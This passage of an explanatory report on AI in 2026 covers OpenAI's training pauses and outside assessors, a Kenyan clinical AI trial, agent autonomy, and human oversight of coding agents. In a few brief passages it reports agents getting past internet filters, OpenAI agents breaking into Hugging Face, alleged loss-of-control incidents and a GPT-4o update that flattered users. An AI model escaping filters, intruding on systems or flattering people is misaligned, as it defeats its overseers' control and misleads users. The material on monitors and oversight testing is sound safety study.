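Governments were less receptive. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety. He thinks the United States can slow down only because of the chip controls. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not limit either country's progress.

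OpenAI has paused training on its own twice. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, it paused the training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed that pause to an agent that had got past internet filters during training and queried an outside chatbot. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

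The second pause therefore lasted less than eight weeks, and OpenAI ended it after fixing a particular weakness. It then launched GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that the model beat Anthropic's best on a test of professional work. This is evidence that a company can pause briefly and stay competitive, but we can't infer much from it about a year-long pause. Neither pause was long enough for much to change in hospitals or legislatures.

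In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace frontier development more generally. It would ease the prisoner's dilemma by binding every company in the country at once.

Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain this last belief, and asks whether he would support a pause that every country joined. This question is useful because it separates the worry about authoritarian states from the other two reasons. Mowshowitz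 also doubts that a law requiring risk reports would achieve much, because a determined company could probably follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would work with four outside organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California had just sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

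| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
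| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers it can use |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. Both stays are much longer than the six days investigators spent on site after the Hugging Face incident. Those investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than human researchers.

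In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is valuable because readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

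Critics compared the programme with Altman's September promise of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and controlling much of what they can investigate. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

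The missing access matters because OpenAI had early signs of trouble before both the update that made GPT-4o flatter users and the Hugging Face break-in. An outsider would be more likely to notice such signs in office conversation than in a list of approved documents. Apollo's narrower questions are still worth answering, and a focused study may make more progress on them than a visitor who can look at everything.

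The four assessments also mostly concern whether OpenAI's models are safe, while an agreement to slow down would require someone to measure how fast the company is progressing. METR's study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring progress. It shows that an outsider with good access can produce an estimate that alarms people, but also that a company can remove much of the supporting data, which a rival would want to see when deciding whether to slow down.

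### Where the two sides agree

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. The two camps have found it easier to agree on policy. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that both camps support measures including transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and complain that the federal government has not adopted them. Amodei's proposals for risk reports and outside auditors largely overlap with these measures.

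More surprisingly, Narayanan also supports regulating full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without human involvement. He considers this a better target than limits on computing power or on superintelligence. Hyperdimensional supports laws to keep people in real control of AI development, though it is wary of policies that would obstruct the ordinary use of AI in research. Amodei's proposed speed limits have the same aim of keeping people in control.

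Lawmakers would still have to define when human control ends. For example, a laboratory might keep a researcher who approves every experiment an AI system proposes but has no time to understand any of them. Narayanan does not think people need to check each task, provided the whole process has enough points of oversight. Amodei would go further and slow frontier development even where people still direct it.

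## Preparing clinicians: an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. In 2025 it built an AI assistant into its clinicians' daily work and took part in two large tests of it. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which anyone could already use in ChatGPT, so Penda's challenge was the slower stage that Narayanan calls adaptation, in which people change how they work. The stronger test was a randomised trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Clinicians with the assistant made better diagnoses and treatment plans, but the researchers could not show that their patients recovered better.

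### A check at each step of the visit

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship instead of a medical degree. They type their notes into an electronic record during the visit. Whenever an officer finishes a section, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the medicines, the assistant, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o without the patient's name. It adds a summary of the relevant guidelines and some facts about Penda's clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the reply has one of three colours:

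- green, for no concerns, which appears as a tick;
- yellow, for moderate concerns, which the officer can open or ignore;
- red, for a possible danger to the patient, which the officer must read and acknowledge before going on.

The officer doesn't have to change anything after acknowledging a red alert. AI Consult only gives advice, so the officer makes every decision about tests, diagnosis and treatment.

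WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert that his heart rate was high and that she should check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert helped because Njeri acted on it, but Penda's officers often did not act on such alerts.

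### Better decisions, similar outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

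Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The reversal may have occurred because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so it does not establish a benefit. WEMU reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the AI group had more failures before adjustment.

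The trial could detect only a very large effect. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from on-screen advice. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at this trial's pace would take more than three years, and Penda would probably have replaced the model by then. Other professions may face the same difficulty, because AI models change faster than researchers can finish large trials of their effects.

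The evidence on the officers' decisions is stronger. The panel reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis and for treatment were about 70% higher with AI. Several specific tasks showed no clear improvement, including prescribing antibiotics correctly and recognising high blood pressure. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, more than the 4 cents per patient that the model cost to run. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of staff and software development.

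The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of the advice to be entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% (42 alerts) to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In the panel's view, only 28% of these responses were justified. Unlike the panel, the officers had met the patients, and the notes may not have recorded all their reasons. Even so, the officers seem to have left a lot of good advice unused, though following every alert would have meant acting on the unsafe or inappropriate advice too.

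### The 2025 study and OpenAI's part in it

Penda and OpenAI had carried out a larger study just before the trial. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits for the AI group and the paper gives 20,589, so two digits were probably swapped.

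A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know that the study was about AI or which officers had used it. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error that mattered clinically.

From March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, down from about 35%, and treatment errors in about 49%, down from about 57%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but treatment errors were still common.

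Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The doctors saw only what the officers had written, and AI Consult prompted officers to write more. By the end, a typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where fuller notes would help most. The doctors also often disagreed with each other, though random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

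OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the research, chose the doctors who rated the visits, advised on the tool's development and took part in the analysis. Of the 18 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI or Penda. The raters did not know about the AI, which limited how much OpenAI could influence their scores, and the researchers published their analysis code, though not the patient data. The later trial is more reassuring because it had a different sponsor and a different panel and also found better diagnoses and treatment plans, though Penda's staff were among its authors too.

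The 2025 study did not show better outcomes for patients either. Penda phoned patients after eight days, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, against 12.3% of the others), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. OpenAI had a similar problem when users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

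### How Penda prepared its officers

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer pressed a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use grew from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Some officers at first feared that it would replace them, but several training sessions and help from colleagues made them more willing to try it. Nearly all their ratings of its advice were positive, but they often skipped it when a case looked familiar. An officer who is confident but wrong sees no reason to press the button, so Penda's second version checked every visit automatically.

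Penda then had to fit the checks to the way officers worked. It first tried running them when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda solved this by checking each section as the officer finished it. Early testers also got too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the standard for histories but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. It added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

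Some problems appeared only in real clinics. During an introductory period in February 2025, officers had some initial training but no continuing support. When many of them used the system at once, its advice arrived too late, and Penda's engineers had to cut the average response time to under three seconds. OpenAI also mentions that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

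Penda measured how officers responded by the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. It could also calculate this rate for officers without AI Consult, because the software checked their notes but hid the results. In the first weeks, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so it concluded that officers were missing or ignoring good advice.

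From March, it supported the AI group much more actively:

1. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool and coached others individually. At training sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care.
2. Coaches persuaded officers who wrote their notes after the visit to write them during it. Otherwise a patient might already have collected the wrong medicine when the alert appeared.
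3. Penda showed each officer their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues' rates. Many were surprised by where they ranked.
4. Managers publicly recognised officers and clinics that used the tool well.

The AI group's left-in-red rate then fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. The officers who responded best got their rate down to zero. Those who responded worst slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally lost interest. Rankings may mainly motivate people who already want to improve.

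Two patients died after AI Consult produced alerts that their officers did not see or may not have seen. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose officer had AI Consult. The software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in February, when alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the group without AI. The software had flagged the danger, but its alerts were hidden from that group. Reviewers thought that both deaths might have been preventable with correct use of AI Consult.

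### Was it the coaching or the software?

Most kinds of error fell further once Penda began its active support. The table shows the reduction in the AI group compared with the other group in the same period.

| Type of error | Introductory period (February) | Active support (March and April) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
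| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In February, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The later figures are clearer, but the margins of error for the two periods overlap, so the true change could be smaller than it looks.

Korom and colleagues take the change as evidence for active support, which probably did help. But their study cannot separate the effect of coaching from the effects of other changes. Penda had also made the software faster and its alerts more reliable during February, and the officers had a month's practice by then. The coaching might have improved care without any AI, because people tend to work more carefully when managers measure and rank them, and the other group had no comparable programme. To separate the effects of the tool and the coaching, Penda would need four groups of officers: one with only the tool, one with only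 coaching, one with both and one with neither.

The trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, and officers with the tool still made better decisions, so a new round of coaching was not essential. But the trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended. Some of the officers had presumably just been through Penda's coaching. Some of those now working without AI may also have learned from using it weeks earlier, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

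Penda is also an unusually favourable place to try this. In 2019 and 2020 it had introduced simpler software with fixed reminders. Together with other improvements, this raised compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Penda also already had electronic records, regular audits and staff who could monitor thousands of AI responses a day. A rural public clinic would have more errors to prevent but far fewer of these resources.

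Acting on alerts also takes time. In the first study, a typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without, and the difference grew with the number of alerts. In the trial, where nobody pressed officers to respond, the typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The clinics may have measured visits differently, but a hospital that wants its staff to use such advice well should probably allow longer appointments.

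### Doctors who simply got GPT-4

An earlier experiment suggests that access alone can achieve little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 50 doctors to work through written descriptions of difficult cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the others had only the usual sources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

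Newer models surpassed the one used in the experiment long ago, and a written case is easier for a model than a real patient because someone has already collected the relevant facts. The experiment is still useful evidence that a good model does not automatically improve its user's performance. The doctors may have asked poor questions, held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers did not test any of these explanations.

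If poor questions were the problem, training or better software could help. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a later trial, gave clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. Penda went further by removing the need to ask a question. It then found that officers also dismissed unrequested advice, and it used coaching to address this.

Clinicians' access to AI keeps getting easier. In October 2026 EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* reported that a version of ChatGPT for clinicians was free to verified medical professionals in the United States. Verification does not show that a clinician knows when to overrule the model.

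### Keeping skills

A clinician who relies on AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 specialists and 1,443 examinations done without such software, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

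In this observational study, the researchers compared the same clinics at two times and did not randomly choose which doctors would get AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between those times. Without similar clinics that never introduced AI for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

A newer Norwegian study found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Less experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 32% of examinations before AI and 40% with it. After the software was removed, their rate returned to about its starting level, adjusted for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' rates hardly changed throughout.

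This study was not randomised either, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Given the results, a loss as large as the one Budzyń found is unlikely among these doctors, but a smaller one is still possible. The results also give little support to the hope that people keep performing better after the AI is removed.

The evidence from Penda is more encouraging, though it comes only from officers who still had the tool. Over the first study, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Officers seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them, or at least to write notes it wouldn't flag. The design may help, because officers have to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, whereas the colonoscopy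 software points to a growth while the doctor is still looking.

Some officers told Obong'o and colleagues that Penda's internet connection sometimes fails, so they need to be able to work without AI Consult in any case. Penda could test this with the hidden checks it already uses, but the death of the patient with chest pain is a strong argument against withholding a red alert for a whole visit. In a small share of visits, Penda could instead delay alerts until the officer had settled on a plan, then show them before the patient left. Officers would sometimes have to take back what they had just told a patient, which they disliked in early testing, but Penda would see whether their unaided judgement was improving or declining.

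## Human guidance of AI agents at work

AI Consult could warn Penda's clinicians, but it could not order a test or prescribe a drug. An AI agent can act on its own, so an employer has to choose which decisions it may make without asking. The employer might give the agent to all its staff on the first day, then let the agent take over decisions one at a time. Most of the evidence on handing decisions to agents comes from programmers, who adopted agents early and whose tools record much of what happens.

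### Six levels of autonomy

*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), describes six levels of autonomy. The table applies them to an employee's expense claim for a business trip, a task adapted from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*.

| Level | Who does what | The expense claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | The employee types every amount into a form |
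| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates small chores | Software reads the amounts from photos of the receipts |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | The AI drafts the claim; the employee corrects and submits it |
| 3. Collaborator | Both set goals and share out the work | The AI suggests how to split a hotel bill; the employee explains which dinner was for a client |
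| 4. Expert | The AI leads; the person gives guidance or does parts of the task | The AI prepares and submits the claim, asking when something is unclear |
| 5. Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | The AI files a claim after every trip without a request |

Anthropic's version of the task is closest to level 4. Claude reads the receipts, sorts the expenses and submits them. When the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit, Claude does not know the limit, so it asks whether it may look up the expense policy.

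Morris and colleagues argue that more capable AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't determine which level people should choose. They expect level 5 to work well only with systems that match or beat 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Even then, people may prefer less autonomy. A learner driver, for instance, needs a car that doesn't drive itself, and a company might have new accountants process some claims by hand so that they learn to recognize false ones.

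*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, but names its five levels after the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The term "consultant" can cause confusion because in the DeepMind scheme it refers to an AI that waits for a person to call on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that when the user is the consultant, the agent takes the initiative in planning and doing the work.

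Neither scale measures how much damage an agent could do. A fully autonomous agent that renames photos can do less damage than a "collaborator" with access to the company's bank account, so it makes sense to choose a level for each action instead of for the whole job. In Anthropic's apps, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". An employee could let Claude read a calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation.

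### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people use this freedom. The company analysed complete sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It could not link these individual actions into whole tasks, so the findings about experience come only from Claude Code.

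At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

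Anthropic concludes that experienced users let an agent work and step in when something goes wrong, while beginners approve every step and so have little reason to interrupt. On this view, a rule requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic would rather ask whether a person can notice a problem and intervene.

The argument is reasonable, but the logs are not enough to show that experienced users have better judgement. They may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start. Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. Claude classified the interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive,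 and 7% to users who already had enough help to continue alone.

The logs don't show when a user misses an agent's mistake, which is the most important thing to know when judging oversight. If Claude deletes the wrong file and the user doesn't notice, the log looks the same as it would if the user had watched carefully and had no reason to object.

People also supervised agents less on harder work. Among customers' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude also made these classifications and sometimes detected a person where there was none. Claude partly compensates for the lower supervision by asking for help. In Claude Code, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent may be confidently wrong, in which case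 it won't ask.

### Do people notice a dangerous command?

Anthropic later tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code. As Willison explains, the vendor replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands in the user's place, caught 89%.

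This is a bad result for approval by clicking. Out of 100 such commands, the testers would let through about 86 and auto mode about 11. If their mistakes were independent, using both checks would still let through nine or ten, so human approval would add very little to auto mode.

Anthropic sells the product that won. The testers worked for a vendor and had less to lose than programmers protecting their own company's files, so real users might do better. They might also do worse, because many dangerous commands are less obvious and real users face these requests for much longer. Anthropic reports elsewhere that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

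The experiment is evidence against approving an agent's steps one at a time, but it doesn't show that watching the agent works better. Someone who watches an agent delete a database sees the command only after it has run. Watching is useful when the agent works slowly enough for someone to stop it, or when someone can undo what it did.

Anthropic also offers an intermediate option called Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the agent's whole plan before it starts. The employee with the receipts would approve one plan instead of dozens of steps. They could catch a misunderstanding about which trip to claim for, but not a mistake Claude makes later while following a sensible plan.

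### When the output doubles

Careful supervision takes time, and agents can produce work faster than people can read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it.

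The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI at the level of use reached by April 2026, after comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

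The company's total pull requests grew even faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The company coped mainly by having software do the reviewing.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
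| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

If the earlier percentages are typical of early 2025, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, so most of the additional reviews were approvals without comments.

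Pull requests that got a careful review took longer to finish after the surge. Before it, 90% of the pull requests that received comments from a person were finished within about 63 hours. In 2026 this took about 73 hours, after a peak of 114. The company's overall speed recovered because more work bypassed careful review.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. The share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. These results suggest that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they are weak evidence that it held up. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and badly organised code may cause trouble for years without anyone removing it.

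Bug fixes also grew faster than other work. He and colleagues estimate that they rose to 2.6 times their earlier level per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used AI to clear old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no records of the bugs themselves. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

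The company is also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new programs. In its older programs, the gain in output was small and could have been due to chance.

Studies of open-source projects show a similar shortage of attention, though they differ on where it occurs. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for code written by humans. Both findings can be true if many changes get no review and the rest are harder to check.

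### How laboratories supervise their own research agents

AI companies face the same problem with the agents that help build their next models. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

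The two descriptions are hard to compare because OpenAI describes which decisions remain with people, whereas Anthropic measures how much of the work Claude leads. Anthropic's wording sounds like level 4 in the DeepMind scheme, where the AI leads and people guide it. OpenAI's intern could be at level 2 or level 4, depending on how often researchers step in after assigning a task. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention, so people there were evidently doing more than setting priorities. But an intervention might mean correcting a flawed experiment or merely restarting a stalled program.

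Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overestimate human involvement, as Claude did in the autonomy study, the true share that Claude leads may be higher than 26%. Neither company's figures measure how many of the agents' mistakes supervisors caught. Setting a task doesn't guarantee control over how an agent does it, as OpenAI learned when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

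Outsiders can see a little of this supervision in the code that AI developers publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts how often somebody other than the author reviewed a pull request at 224 organisations. For work with no trace of AI, the rate stayed at about 80%. It was typically 8 percentage points lower for work with traces of AI, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already lower than other people's in early 2024, at about 50%, so agents do not explain the whole difference. Private research code may get more or less attention than public code.

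### Keeping approval from becoming a formality

Critics of human oversight argue that a person who approves everything provides only the appearance of control. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for Claude Code's requests at 93%. That rate alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless. It is much more worrying given the experiment in which testers also approved most of the dangerous commands. Such approval may even do harm if managers drop other precautions because they believe somebody is checking.

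One remedy is to ask for approval only when it matters. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends sorting actions by their impact and by how easily someone can reverse them. The agent takes some actions alone, notifies a person about others and waits for approval of the rest. An agent handling expenses might file a $12 taxi fare alone, notify the finance team of a $150 train ticket and wait for approval of a hotel bill above the company's limit. The company would also need to limit the total the agent can file alone, or the agent could file hundreds of mistaken taxi fares without anyone checking them.

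Making more actions reversible reduces the number that need approval. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an employer required approval only for those, the reviewer could consider each one carefully. But a mistake can be reversed only if someone notices it in time. A finance team could hold each payment for a day, which would help only if someone checked the payments during that day.

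People also need a clear account of what they are approving. In Aalto University's *Security, Limits, and Responsible Use*, part of a computing course, an assistant drafts a support ticket and shows it to the operator, who must confirm it before the assistant creates the ticket. The course also recommends logging the information the model used and what it proposed. For the expense claim, a useful report would put the hotel bill and the relevant rule at the top, not among thirty taxi fares. The finance team should check the report against the expense system's own records, because an agent that misread a receipt will probably repeat the error in its report.

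Finally, somebody has to be responsible for each decision. AWS advises employers to record who made it, when and why. This discourages careless approval, but it is unfair to blame a reviewer who had no time to read the work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers' workload doubled while the official target covered only merged pull requests. The researchers recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A named reviewer should also be able to refuse more work or stop the agent, because otherwise they are held responsible for work they cannot control.

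An employer can check whether all this works by planting mistakes, as Anthropic did. A finance team could add a duplicate hotel bill to the agent's claims every month and count how often the reviewer catches it. If the reviewer usually does, and the agent's own mistakes are rare and easy to fix, the employer has a good reason to let the agent file more claims alone. If the reviewer usually misses the duplicate, the employer should fix the review before giving the agent more work.

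## Training the public and the workforce

An employer can test whether staff notice an AI agent's mistakes by planting some in its work. Teaching staff to notice them is harder. The European Union legally requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but it no longer sets a level that staff should reach. AI companies offer free courses, mostly about their own products, and mainly report how many people have taken part. Neither approach has produced much evidence that people become better at judging AI's work.

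### The duty in Article 4

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. The think tank Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) describes the EU as the first jurisdiction to impose such a duty across its whole economy. The duty applies to providers, which supply AI systems under their own name, and to deployers, which use AI in their work. It covers a travel agency that uses a chatbot to plan customers' holidays, but not someone using one to plan their own. The agency must also consider contractors and others who use AI on its behalf.

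The act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities and risks. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed what employers must do about AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new wording together.

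| | Before 27 July 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's duty | Take measures to ensure, as far as it can, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy | Take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy |
| The level each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no further definition | The employer need not guarantee any specific level |
| Official help under Article 4 | None mentioned | The Commission and member states must support employers, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

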